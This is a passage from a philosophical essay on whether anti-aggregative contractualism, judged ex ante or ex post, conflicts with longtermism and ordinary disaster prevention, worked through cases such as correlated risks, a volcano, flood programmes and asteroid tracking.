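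The patient's claim is about 20,000 times as strong as any of these, so a strict non-aggregationist must treat the patient, however many other people the disease threatens. Judging ex post has made no difference to this view. A partial aggregationist must still decide whether the 100 million claims are relevant. If they are, they sum to 500,000 and the partial aggregationist should choose the pills, as before.

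### What we could say to the patient

Curran argues that the claims are not relevant, because of what we could tell the patient we leave to die. If the risks are independent, we can tell him that about 5,000 other people would have died if we had treated him. We can't say this if the risks are correlated, because then treating him would almost certainly have led to no other deaths. Curran doubts that we can weigh such heavily discounted claims against his without disrespect. She adds that we don't expect anybody to suffer the harm we would be adding up, and that the claims fail her Sacrifice Test, since nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a tiny increase in their own risk of death.

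On this account, an expected number of deaths has no moral significance in itself. It usually matters because it is roughly the number of people who will die, but it is far from that number when the risks are correlated so that either everyone dies or no one does.

We could still truthfully explain to the patient that, without the pills, there was a 1 in 20,000 chance that 100 million people would die. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, considers a similar choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. Francis argues that we should protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives in expectation, and that doing so would not disrespect the Texans even if it turned out to be wrong.

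That seems right. Putting sore throats ahead of someone's life is disrespectful because nobody with a sore throat stands to lose anything comparable. But each New Yorker could lose their life, although they probably won't.

Curran's point about adding up harm is also less persuasive here than in Late Train, where no passenger suffers the sum of the delays. If the risks in Chancy Treatment are independent, about 5,000 people die. If the correlated disease strikes, 100 million people die. The two versions differ in how likely the deaths are and how many there would be, but we don't need to imagine a being who suffers the total in either version.

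### The order of the steps

Curran discounts the claims first and then tests whether they are relevant. In the published version of the argument, she considers an objection from Kacper Kowalczyk, who suggested reversing these steps. If we test relevance first, we compare the death of each person at risk with the death of the patient. These harms are equally serious, so all 100 million claims pass. We then discount each claim to 0.005 and add them up. The total is 500,000, which easily outweighs the patient's claim.

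The result depends on whether we apply the relevance test before or after discounting claims. If we could add claims freely, it would make no difference whether we discounted them before or after adding. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates this with Arthur's choice between ten patients and research on AI security, where 100 million claims to escape death come to the equivalent of about 50 in either order. But a relevance test drops individual claims that are too weak, and whether a claim is too weak depends on whether we have discounted it yet.

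Curran replies to Kowalczyk with the example of a proposed flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would make many flights much shorter but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the islander. It seems clear that we may open the route. But if we test relevance before discounting, we must compare shorter journeys with a death, so the travellers' claims don't count. We could then never impose even the slightest risk of death for the sake of a lesser benefit, however many people would enjoy it.

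Suppose the risk to the islander is 1 in 100 million and each traveller's claim to a shorter journey has a strength of 0.001. If we discount first, the islander's claim falls to 0.000001. Each traveller's claim is then 1,000 times as strong, so we may open the route.

This is a good objection to ignoring probability when we test relevance. It shows that an improbable death shouldn't prevent us from counting lesser benefits, but it doesn't show that Curran's order is right. Longtermists need a different claim, that an improbable death can itself count against a death that is certain. A suitable procedure might allow both.

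### Looking for a third procedure

We could test relevance separately within each possible outcome, and only then discount the claims by their probability and add them up. In the outcome where the plane would crash, the travellers' claims are irrelevant. In the far more likely outcome where it wouldn't, no serious claim competes with theirs, so their claims count almost in full and we may open the route. In the correlated version of Chancy Treatment, the 100 million claims to escape death count in the outcome where the disease would strike, and they outweigh the patient's claim even after discounting.

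Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, shows what is wrong with this method. Anne is trapped in a mine, and we can either rescue her or cure a very large number of sore throats. She is almost certainly alive, but there is a small chance that she has already died and the rescue will achieve nothing. In that outcome, no one has a claim that competes with curing the sore throats, so they count.

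Suppose the chance that Anne is dead is 1 in 1,000 and a claim to be cured of a sore throat has a strength of 0.01. Anne's claim is then worth 99.9 and each sore throat claim 0.00001, so ten million sore throats, together worth 100, outweigh her life. Since every real rescue might fail, a partial aggregationist who used this method could hardly ever put a life ahead of a large enough number of trivial benefits.

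We might instead compare each claim with the strongest competing claim in any possible outcome. If we do this before discounting, the flight-path problem returns. In Steuwer's version, Anne is almost certainly dead, but the small chance that she is alive would prevent us from counting the claims of people with chronic pain, however many there were.

If we discount first, the result can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Steuwer imagines a sinking ship with 10,000 people aboard, of whom at most one is still alive, and a 50 per cent chance that nobody is. If we treat each possible survivor as a separate outcome, each person's claim falls by a factor of 20,000, from 100 to 0.005, and may be outweighed by small benefits for others. An identified person with a 50 per cent chance of being alive would have a claim of 50. We can remove the difference by talking about "the survivor", whoever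 that is, much as Curran does with the victims in the independent version. But Steuwer argues that this fails when the people aboard face different kinds of harm, because the possible outcomes then differ in more than who the victim is.

Steuwer concludes that ex post versions of partial aggregation are far from a developed alternative to judging ex ante. Two other proposals combine the ex ante and ex post perspectives.

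Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, compares one person's overall prospects with the harms that others might actually suffer. A possible harm counts if the person facing it would be permitted to avoid it rather than improve the first person's prospects. We then discount the harms that count, add them up and see whether they outweigh what is at stake on the other side. This gives plausible answers in all three cases:

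- Nobody has to die to save a stranger, so all 100 million possible deaths count against the patient's claim, and together they outweigh it.
- Nobody has to give up a much shorter journey to spare a stranger a 1 in 100 million risk, so the travellers' interests count.
- Anyone would have to put up with a sore throat to give Anne a nearly certain chance of life, so the sore throats don't count.

Steuwer thinks the failure of purely ex post reasoning casts doubt on Lazar's principle, because the principle relies partly on such reasoning. But Anne's case doesn't seem to refute the principle, since Lazar weighs the sore throats against her overall chances and not separately in the unlikely outcome where she is dead.

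Lazar's principle allows someone to lose the protection of a claim because the combined interests on the other side are large enough. This is a drawback for people who are attracted to partial aggregation because it compares individuals one by one. Lazar accepts this, arguing that how much we must sacrifice for others can depend on how many of them we would save.

Francis keeps the one-to-one comparison but distinguishes three senses of a claim's strength: how much it adds to the total, its ability to remain relevant when competing with stronger claims, and its power to make other claims irrelevant. Francis proposes that the first and third depend on a person's expected loss, but that the second depends on the worst harm the person might suffer.

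In the correlated version of Chancy Treatment, each person might die, so each claim remains relevant. Each claim adds only 0.005 to the total, but there are 100 million of them. The islander's claim also remains relevant, but it has almost no power to exclude the travellers' claims. Anne will almost certainly die without our help, so her claim has almost its full power to exclude the sore-throat claims.

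| Procedure | Correlated Chancy Treatment | Flight path | Anne, almost certainly alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, then test relevance | Treat the patient | Open the route | Rescue Anne |
| Test relevance, then discount | Hand out the pills | Keep it closed | Rescue Anne |
| Test within each outcome, then discount | Hand out the pills | Open the route | Cure the sore throats |
| Lazar's hybrid | Hand out the pills | Open the route | Rescue Anne |
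| Francis's proposal | Hand out the pills | Open the route | Rescue Anne |

A partial aggregationist can therefore accept Curran's verdict about the flight path and still support preventing catastrophes. This does not help a strict non-aggregationist, who never adds the surviving claims together.

Francis's proposal also has a drawback. Suppose we can either save one Californian, chosen at random, from being killed or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. No Californian faces more than a tiny risk, so none of their claims is strong enough to exclude the migraines from consideration, and the proposal implies that we should let the Californian die if there are enough Texans. Joe Horton, a critic of partial aggregation, considers it bizarre to put a known person's life ahead of any number of trivial harms but not to do the same when we don't know who will die.

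Francis replies that we already seem to accept something like this. Making in-flight entertainment systems adds to air pollution, and by a rough estimate based on the industry's share of the world economy, this causes 100 to 330 deaths a year. It isn't obvious that we must stop making the systems. If they leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, it would seem much more plausible that we must stop.

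The example shows that many people react differently when they don't know who the victims are, though habit and ignorance of the deaths may explain some of the difference. In any case, Francis's proposal gives longtermists only a limited gain, because the claims of the 100 million citizens in Arthur's case can count against the patients' claims but can't exclude trivial ones. The citizens' claims sum to 5,000, so if a claim to be cured of a minor ailment has a strength of 0.001, Arthur should cure slightly more than five million minor ailments rather than fund the research. A full aggregationist would agree, but many people who reject aggregation would not.

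### The same deaths, together or apart

Curran's argument depends on treating two policies differently when they would prevent the same expected number of deaths. To see how much this matters, suppose we divide the 100 million people into groups, and the people in each group live or die together, independently of the other groups. In every row below, each person has a 0.005 per cent risk of dying and the expected number of deaths is 5,000.

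| Number of groups | People in each group | Chance that anyone dies | Strongest ex post claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 63% | 63 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 | 100 million | 0.005% | 0.005 |

If a claim is relevant only when it is at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim, a partial aggregationist who discounts first will hand out the pills when there are 20,000 groups but treat the patient when there are 1,000. Each person's risk is the same in both cases. With fewer groups, the deaths are just more likely to happen together, and more people will die if any do.

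Francis turns this thought into an argument. Suppose that a lottery will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers at random, and that we can either stop it or save one Californian from certain death. Almost everyone would stop the lottery. A partial aggregationist who agrees must accept that each New Yorker's claim to escape a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is relevant to the Californian's claim. But if we assess claims one by one, a claim's relevance can't depend on how many other people we would also help, or on whether the people at risk would all die in the same outcome. Each New Yorker's claim must therefore remain relevant when there is instead a 1 in 10,000 risk that all eight million will die together.

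An opponent could reject either of two premises in this argument. A partial aggregationist who judges ex ante can deny that we should stop the lottery, but must then accept the implausible verdict about the two missiles. One who judges ex post can say that the lottery creates strong claims and the correlated risk does not, because only in the lottery is somebody certain to die.

Michael Otsuka defends the second kind of view. He argues that the person who will die is a real individual, so we can give that person a strong claim even though we don't know who it is. Francis objects that the strength of the claim would then depend on how many others are at risk. Suppose Bill has one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and he will die if his number is drawn. Surely we may let him run that risk to prevent 99 million broken fingers. But if 99 million people each hold a ticket, somebody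 will almost certainly die, and on an ex post view we must stop the lottery and let the fingers break. Bill's chance of dying is the same in both cases, so on that view, whether we may let him run the risk depends on how many others hold tickets.

This is awkward for an opponent of aggregation, who is supposed to care about what each person has at stake. But someone who judges ex post can reply that the other tickets matter because they affect whether anyone is likely to die. Jay Zameska's argument in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* supports this reply. It gives priority to standpoints that we know somebody occupies, and we can be confident that there will be victims only in the independent version of Chancy Treatment.

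Zameska's distinction gives a reason to treat the cases differently, but it is hard to see why the difference should be so large. Even independent risks make it only overwhelmingly likely, not certain, that somebody will die. As the groups in the table get larger, the chance that nobody dies rises gradually, and so does the number who would die if things went badly. Someone who discounts first weakens each claim as the probability falls, until the claim no longer counts, and can then give no weight to the growing number of people who might die.

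Steuwer makes a similar objection to Otsuka's view, on which we consider only the claim of whoever would be worst off in each outcome. If a correlated risk is small enough, that claim is very weak, and we might have to cure sore throats instead of preventing the catastrophe, however many people it would kill. Curran avoids part of this objection by counting a separate claim for everyone who could die. But if none of those claims is relevant, counting them separately doesn't change the result.

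The same problem arises when the competing claim is trivial. Each citizen in Arthur's case has a discounted claim of 0.00005, while a claim to be cured of a minor ailment has a strength of 0.001. A strict non-aggregationist would therefore have to cure one person's minor ailment rather than halve the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, and so would a partial aggregationist who used a threshold of one half. Curran's Sacrifice Test may avoid this result, since most people would probably say that you may refuse even a very slight risk of death to cure a stranger's minor ailment.

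### What everyone would choose beforehand

Longtermists who retreat to an ex post view also take on its other problems. The best known is that it conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle, on which we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects. Ann's choice of vaccine was one example. In a similar case from Francis, a vaccine protects 100 million children from a nasty but nonfatal disease, but gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of dying from the vaccine. The vaccine may improve every child's prospects, but about 100 children will die, so someone who judges ex post must withhold it unless the disease is serious enough to count against a death.

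The result becomes stranger if the risk is correlated across children. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single fault in the vaccine will kill all 100 million children, and that otherwise it is harmless. Each child's risk of death and the expected number of deaths are the same as before. But someone who discounts first now finds only very weak claims against the vaccine, and may have to use it. They would reject a vaccine that will kill about 100 children and accept one that might kill every child in the country. Many people would find the second vaccine more frightening, and even those who don't would hardly think the correlation makes it safer.

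Francis thinks the conflict with people's prospects is a persuasive but not decisive objection to ex post views, because the vaccine turns out not to have been in the interest of the children who die. In *Risks and weak aggregation*, Walen (2020) offers another way to avoid the conflict. He argues that people with potentially conflicting ex post claims sometimes have a duty to waive them for the sake of others, and that we should judge those cases ex ante. This may explain why we can use the vaccine that will kill about 100 children. It doesn't settle the choice between the patient and the pills, where the conflict remains.

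Curran mentions further problems with judging ex post. Someone who does so may have to forbid ordinary activities that are almost certain to kill somebody eventually, and may have to approve a set of acts while rejecting each one individually.

People's interests before they know who the patient will be also count against treating the patient in the correlated version of Chancy Treatment. Suppose all 100,000,001 people are equally likely to be the patient. If our policy is to treat the patient, each person has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying with everyone else. If our policy is to hand out the pills, each has about a 1 in 100 million chance of being the patient we leave to die. The second policy is about 5,000 times safer for everyone. Francis credits Otsuka with suggesting that even people who reject aggregation could defend a policy of protecting the larger group on these grounds.

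The suggestion works best for a government that chooses a policy before anyone is ill, since everyone then stands to gain from it. It is less useful to longtermists because people alive today already know which group they are in, a point Moreno made about agreeing in advance to save the larger group.

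## Whether the same reasoning forbids disaster prevention

Governments pay for flood defences, earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans, although most of these measures save nobody in most years. Hardly anyone thinks this spending is wrong. Like the catastrophes that worry longtermists, a flood or an eruption threatens many people together. If Curran's argument rules out reducing a small risk of global catastrophe while known patients need treatment, it seems to rule out ordinary disaster prevention too.

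Curran raises this objection herself and admits that a contractualist would find the implication hard to accept. The objection matters in practice because some philosophers want governments to use contractualism instead of cost-benefit analysis when deciding on lockdowns and similar measures. Bognar argues against this use in *Trading off lives and livelihoods*.

### A volcano and a patient

In a case called Natural Disaster, ten million people live below a volcano that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of erupting and killing them all. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger. In a distant city, a patient called Donald will die unless we pay for an expensive treatment, and we can't afford both the project and the treatment.

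The project would prevent 5,000 deaths in expectation. But if Donald's claim has a strength of 100, each citizen's ex ante claim has a strength of only 0.05. Judging ex post doesn't change this, because the citizens will either all die or all survive, so each of the ten million possible deaths is still discounted to 0.05. A strict non-aggregationist must therefore treat Donald, and so must a partial aggregationist who counts only claims at least half as strong as his.

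The result of Curran's Sacrifice Test is less clear here than in the case of Harry, who must cross a road to save a choking child. Many people might say that Harry could refuse to run a 1 in 2,000 risk of death for a stranger. If so, the citizens' claims count, and their total of 500,000 easily outweighs Donald's claim. But this reasoning would not help a government trying to prevent much rarer disasters.

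If the ten million people instead ran separate 0.05 per cent risks of dying from a disease, as in the independent version of Chancy Treatment, someone who judges ex post could protect them. Some philosophers argue that ex post contractualists should follow a principle that Zameska calls "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss". The expected number of deaths is 5,000 in both cases, so the principle seems to require us to treat the volcano and the disease alike.

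The disease is also a problem for those who judge ex ante. John connects their view with the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox", a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, though perhaps not all.

### Programmes instead of single projects

Curran first replies that we should judge whole programmes, such as a national policy on natural disasters, rather than each project within them. A single project will probably save nobody. But if a government protects enough places, disaster will eventually strike one of them, and the people who survive because of the programme have strong ex post claims, whoever they turn out to be.

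She illustrates the reply with two cases. In Lottery, you can either save one life or take one ticket in a lottery with N tickets. If your ticket wins, you save 100,000 people who would otherwise die. When N is 1,000, the ticket saves 100 lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly lose, so each of the 100,000 people has a claim of strength only 0.1. In Grand Lottery, you can either save X lives or take one ticket in each of X such lotteries.

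Each ticket loses with probability 1 − 1/N. If the lotteries are independent, all X tickets lose with probability (1 − 1/N)^X, so the chance of at least one win is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^X. The table shows the results when N is 1,000.

| Lotteries entered (and lives given up) | Chance of at least one win | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 500 | 39% | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
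| 1,200 | 70% | 120,000 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 300,000 |

If each lottery has many tickets, a person who holds one ticket in each of as many lotteries as there are tickets in each has about a 63 per cent chance of being drawn at least once. With three times as many lotteries, the chance is about 95 per cent. A strict non-aggregationist would not accept the first case as enough, since a claim of 63 is still much weaker than a claim of 100. A claim of 95 is nearly equal to a claim of 100, and Curran thinks contractualists may then save the greater number.

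In every row, 100 lives are saved in expectation for each life given up, yet on Curran's account the right choice changes as the numbers grow. Suppose 3,000 towns must each choose between treating one patient and building a flood barrier that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the town's inhabitants. If the town councils decide separately, each must treat its patient. If a national government decides for all of them, it may build the barriers, even though each barrier still leaves one patient untreated and has the same chance of saving a town. Curran acknowledges that philosophers usually regard this feature of ex post views as a defect.

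The reply also doesn't help someone who judges ex ante, because each inhabitant still gains only a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, however many other towns have barriers. Curran mentions a variant in which we hold X tickets in a single lottery, as when several measures protect the same town from floods. The chance of winning is then X/N, and each inhabitant's ex ante claim grows as we add measures. But the measures together can't remove more than the original danger, so the citizens below the volcano could never have a claim stronger than 0.05.

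The numbers in Natural Disaster are too extreme for the reply to work. With a risk of 1 in 2,000, we would have to protect about 6,000 such cities to have a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one. They would contain 60 billion people, more than seven times the world's population. A realistic programme must therefore target more frequent disasters. For example, if 30 towns each have a 10 per cent chance of a fatal flood, protecting them all gives us about a 96 per cent chance of saving at least one.

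### Weak programmes and useless measures

Curran admits that this reply does not justify many good programmes. Most people would think a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives well worth considering, but a claim discounted by 30 per cent is weaker than an undiscounted one, so a strict non-aggregationist must still put the patients first. Curran suggests that contractualists could accept this limit, since they can at least justify the programmes it would be most absurd to reject. Or they could allow some aggregation, for example by counting claims that are at least half as strong as the strongest. The programme's 100,000 claims, at 70 each, would then sum to seven million, while the 1,200 patients' claims, at 100 each, would sum to 120,000.

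She also admits that useless measures can "piggyback" on good programmes. If we add a measure that saves nobody to a programme that will almost certainly save lives, the enlarged programme will still almost certainly save lives. Curran's account permits the addition as long as it doesn't undermine the programme and its cost doesn't create claims as numerous and strong as those in the programme's favour. Suppose the programme will save 100,000 people and the useless measure costs as much as treating Donald. His single claim is not enough to rule out the enlarged programme, so we could fund the useless measure and let him die.

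Judging each measure by what it adds to the programme would undervalue the volcano project. Adding it to the 30 flood defences would raise the programme's chance of saving anybody by only about 0.002 percentage points, so it would count as hardly better than a useless project, even though it saves 5,000 lives in expectation. We could distinguish the two by how many lives each saves in expectation, but Curran denies that expected numbers matter in themselves.

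Longtermists could try the same method and group many projects against global catastrophes into one programme. Curran thinks this would be impractical because each project changes the odds so little. If every project had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, we would need about three million of them to be 95 per cent confident that one would work. Their chances would not be fully independent, since projects often rely on similar assumptions. But longtermists don't need three million projects if they can justify a single project by grouping it with flood defences. Unless Curran can exclude useless measures from such a group, she can't exclude research on AI safety either.

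Judging programmes as a whole can also forbid things we want to allow. In Curran's example, a flight path over a remote island will probably kill nobody, but a national policy on flight paths, roads and building sites will almost certainly kill someone. If we must judge that policy as a whole, someone who judges ex post must apparently reject it whenever its benefits to each person are too small to count against a death.

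### Measures that are known to work

Curran's second reply applies to single projects. A project may have a low chance of saving lives because the disaster is unlikely or because the measure is unlikely to work. Earthquake-resistant design reliably saves lives when an earthquake comes, and good evacuation plans do the same when a volcano erupts. We are unsure that they will save anyone only because we don't know whether disaster will strike. Curran thinks the main doubt about projects for the far future is whether they will work.

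This matters because a longer period makes only the first kind of measure more likely to save lives. If a city has a 1 per cent chance of a severe earthquake each year, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries. Stronger buildings will therefore almost certainly save lives eventually, provided that people maintain the same standards. By contrast, if a theory about controlling AI has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being correct, relying on it for 2,000 years won't raise that chance.

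Curran calls it a peculiar result that contractualists can then favour some projects with very long-term benefits. These projects reliably deal with serious harms we can expect to happen eventually, rather than offering a tiny chance of preventing something enormously bad.

The reply depends heavily on how long a period we consider. If the volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting each year, the chance of an eruption is only about 39 per cent over 1,000 years and takes about 6,000 years to reach 95 per cent. Few engineering works last that long, and the money for repairs could treat other patients. Many sensible precautions fail if we credit them only with the years in which they will work, whereas almost any proven measure against a recurring danger, however rare, passes if we may consider any period.

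Asteroid defence shows that the distinction between proven and unproven measures does not match the one between ordinary prudence and longtermism. Astronomers can find large asteroids and calculate their paths decades ahead, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Nobody has yet had to deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, but the methods for finding and tracking asteroids are well tested. Tracking will probably save nobody this century, mainly because a large impact is so unlikely. Curran lists asteroid impacts among the catastrophes that produce weak claims, yet her second reply seems to justify a permanent tracking programme as easily as an evacuation plan.

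Some ordinary precautions fall on the other side. A government may fund vaccine research without knowing whether a working vaccine is possible. To isolate the difference, suppose that the volcano will certainly erupt and that the only barrier has a 1 in 2,000 chance of holding. Each citizen gains as much from this barrier as from the original project, and both save 5,000 lives in expectation. It is hard to see why we should build the original project rather than treat Donald, but treat Donald rather than build the barrier. If anything, many people would find the certain eruption more urgent.

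Curran considers it an advantage of ex post contractualism that it gives us little reason to reduce risks that are already tiny. This avoids "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which someone exploits our concern for expected value by promising an astronomical benefit with a minuscule probability. But the volcano's risk is also low, so the ex post claims against it are weak too. A rule that excludes tiny risks must still allow disaster prevention, and distinguishing risks by the source of their low probability doesn't give us such a rule.

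The size of the effort also matters. One donation may hardly affect the risk of a global catastrophe, but governments can decide on much larger programmes. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the usual argument for longtermism may hold up better for institutions than for individuals. If a worldwide effort reduced the risk of a catastrophe this century from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, each person's chance of avoiding it would rise by five percentage points, which is 100 times what each citizen gains from the volcano project.

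The effort would still have a 95 per cent chance of making no difference, so it would not meet Curran's standard of almost certainly saving lives. A strict non-aggregationist would have to treat Donald instead. But the volcano project falls much further short of that standard, so anyone who thinks we should protect the city cannot dismiss the worldwide effort just because it will probably change nothing. Our poor control of the distant future also doesn't show that we can't reduce a danger in the coming decades, even if most of the people who would benefit live much later. Whether a worldwide effort could achieve a reduction of that size is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for asteroids, pandemics and AI.

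### Long-term projects with near-certain effects

Someone who judges ex ante and wants to help the far future will look for what Curran calls "sure thing" interventions. Her examples are leaving money in trust and hastening progress.

Curran exempts trusts from her argument, but a trust may escape it only if we judge claims ex post. Suppose a fund will certainly save 1,000 lives in two centuries, when ten billion people are alive, but we can't predict whose. Ex post, 1,000 people have full-strength claims. Ex ante, each of the ten billion has a 1 in 10 million chance of being saved, and so a claim of 0.00001. The trustees could divide the money equally so that everyone was certain to receive something, but each share would be very small.

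Hastening progress also gives each later person only a small benefit. If well-being rises by 1 per cent a year, reaching each stage five years sooner leaves each later person about 5 per cent better off. Over an eighty-year life, that is worth about four extra good years, while saving a forty-year-old who would live to eighty provides forty. Each later person's claim to faster progress is then a tenth as strong as the forty-year-old's claim to be saved, so it doesn't count if a claim must be at least half as strong as the competing one. If well-being eventually reaches a limit, people who live after that gain nothing from our reaching it sooner.

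Some people would gain much more than these averages. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, finding a cure five years sooner saves about 500,000 people. Ex post, each of them has a claim as strong as Donald's. But they are all people who would have died during those five years, and anyone who falls ill later can have the cure either way. The strongest claims in favour of faster progress may therefore belong to people in the next few generations rather than the far future.

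Heikkinen suspects this pattern is general, because the larger a benefit to the far future, the less certain we usually are of providing it. There may be exceptions, such as sealing a store of poison, but they are a small part of what longtermists propose and don't include most attempts to prevent extinction.

### Three readings of the conflict

Curran ends her article with three possible responses. The first is to keep the objection to aggregation and reject longtermism, at least as a duty based on doing good for others. Her argument doesn't cover self-interested reasons that people alive today may have to prevent a catastrophe.

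The second is to reason in the opposite direction. If anti-aggregative views imply that we should neglect catastrophic risks, and we clearly shouldn't, those views must be false. On this reading, the far future is simply a useful counterexample in a debate about aggregation. The volcano is a better counterexample, because anti-aggregationists can deny the disputed duty to put the far future first, but few of them would deny that governments may protect a city.

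Norcross (1998) uses judgements about risk to argue directly for aggregation. He thinks most people accept that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five in expectation. Most people also accept that the five million running that risk is better than each of them having a moderate headache for a day. If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million headaches. Someone who objects to aggregation only in matters of duty can accept this conclusion and still say that we must prevent the death. Those who object to adding up value must reject one of the two judgements or deny transitivity.

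Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues from cases of risk that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. To illustrate how risk can cause trouble for such views, suppose we face three million choices, each between sparing one person a migraine and removing a one-in-a-million risk of death from someone else. In any one choice, it seems reasonable to prevent the migraine. But if we do so every time, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one person will die, and partial aggregationists usually hold that no number of migraines can outweigh a death.

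Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same kind of conflict arises even without risk. Wu argues that the real conflict is between partial aggregation and a set of principles about how choices made at different times must fit together, and that we have independent reasons to reject those principles. If Wu is right, a view may not be defective just because it implies that a series of acts can be wrong when each act is right. That would make it easier for Curran to judge a disaster programme differently from the projects within it, though it would not stop useless measures from piggybacking.

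Curran's third response is that both intuitions remain attractive after we notice the conflict. A plausible theory should rule out letting the man on the track die so that passengers arrive on time, and it should at least permit us to guard against catastrophes. She suggests that "there might not be a moral theory that can consistently do both".

That seems too pessimistic about these two judgements. Lazar's hybrid principle and Francis's proposal both save the man on the track and protect the city, because they let a possible death, but not a late arrival, count against a certain death. Frick's pluralism may too, since it gives weight to the number of expected deaths as well as to the strongest claim. These theories have other problems. Francis's proposal, for instance, would still let enough minor ailments take priority over protecting the city.

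## How this objection differs from others to longtermism

Critics of longtermism often object to something other than aggregation. People who discount for time deny that a life a thousand years from now counts as much as a life today. People with person-affecting views deny that extra happy people make the world better. Others distrust tiny probabilities and deny that a 1 in 100 million chance of saving 100 trillion lives is as good as saving a million. An anti-aggregationist can agree with longtermists on all three points and deny only that small or improbable benefits to many people can outweigh one person's much stronger claim.

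*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists these as separate ways to resist longtermism. So does Heikkinen's thesis, according to Effective Thesis' *Evaluating Strong Longtermism*. The objections are easy to confuse because they all apply to a typical project to prevent extinction. To separate them, we need choices to which only one applies.

### Four test cases

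Suppose we can prevent only one of two deaths, each otherwise certain. One person is alive today and would lose forty years of life. The other will exist whatever we do and would die 500 years from now, losing fifty years. The future person would lose more, so only someone who discounts for time would save the present one. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a loss in 500 years counts for about 1/145 as much as the same loss now.

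Suppose we can either give an existing person forty more good years or create a new person next year who will have eighty. On a person-affecting view, we should help the existing person, because nobody is worse off for not being created. With one person on each side, there is nothing to aggregate, so the objection to aggregation doesn't apply. An anti-aggregationist may also think that claims to be created are weak, but rejecting aggregation doesn't commit them to that.

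In the third case, one person can choose between 1 unit of well-being for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of ten million units. The person would enjoy either prize on the same day, and the choice affects nobody else. The gamble has an expected value of 10 units, so only someone who distrusts tiny probabilities would refuse it.

In the last case, Curran's Late Train, two million passengers would each lose one unit and a man would lose a million. Everyone involved is already alive, and we know what will happen to them. Lisa's Choice would be a less precise test because her patients' ailments are spread over centuries, so someone who discounts for time might object too.

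In the table, each critic rejects one premise and otherwise reasons as a longtermist does.

| | Two deaths | A new person | One person's gamble | Late Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every premise | Save the future person | Create the new person | Take the gamble | Let the train run on |
| Discounts for time | Save the present person | Create the new person | Take the gamble | Let the train run on |
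| Has a person-affecting view | Save the future person | Help the existing person | Take the gamble | Let the train run on |
| Distrusts tiny probabilities | Save the future person | Create the new person | Take the sure gain | Let the train run on |
| Rejects aggregation | Save the future person | Create the new person | Take the gamble | Stop the train |

### Discounting for time

One common reason to discount future benefits is that they may never arrive. Another is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) reports that some philosophers have recently used this view, or something close to it, to resist longtermism.

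Perhaps the best argument for such a preference appeals to partiality. Most people think we may care more about our own children than about strangers, and our descendants become more distant relations with each generation. But this only supports favouring people we are close to, so it gives us no reason to save a stranger in another country today rather than a stranger in 500 years.

Pure time preference also has extreme results over long periods. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a Roman 2,000 years ago should have prevented one death in his own time rather than 400 million today. Wilkinson holds that helping someone is no less important because they were born in 2960 rather than 1960, if we can help them as easily and predictably. Few philosophers writing about longtermism dispute this, and anti-aggregationists can object to longtermism without disputing it.

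### Creating happy people and miserable people

Wilkinson notes that Kieran Setiya and Michael Plant have both argued against longtermism using the idea behind person-affecting views, that an outcome cannot be worse unless it is worse for someone. This idea weakens the case for improving future lives as well as the case for creating more of them, because of the non-identity problem.

Wilkinson replies with an argument that we can illustrate with three outcomes:

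- In A, Pia, who is alive now, has a life worth 100, and two future people, Quinn and Rosa, have lives worth 50.
- In B, Pia has a life worth 50, and two different future people have lives worth 100.
- In C, Pia and Quinn have lives worth 100 and Rosa has a life worth 50.

B and C each contain two lives worth 100 and one worth 50, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. C is better than A, because it is better for Quinn and worse for nobody. So B must be better than A, even though B is worse for Pia and A is worse for nobody who would exist in B.

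Someone with a person-affecting view will probably answer that it does matter who has which life. Wilkinson therefore offers a second proof that allows for this. It assumes only that we can always compare two outcomes containing the same number of people, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that one outcome is better than another if the same people exist in both, some are better off and none are worse off. Anyone who denies that outcomes like B can be better than outcomes like A must reject one of these assumptions. The first is probably the easiest to give up.

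A related view, the procreation asymmetry, is that adding a miserable person makes the world worse, but adding a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. Many people find this intuitive, but Nils Holtug objected that it seems to favour extinction, for the same reason it seemed to count against Beard and Kaczmarek's group of 999 happy people and one miserable one.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this objection fails. It assumes that adding something neutral to something bad always gives a bad result, which defenders of the asymmetry have independent reasons to deny. Suppose Afryea could live alone with a life worth 5. Consider two ways of adding Beom-seok:

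| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – |
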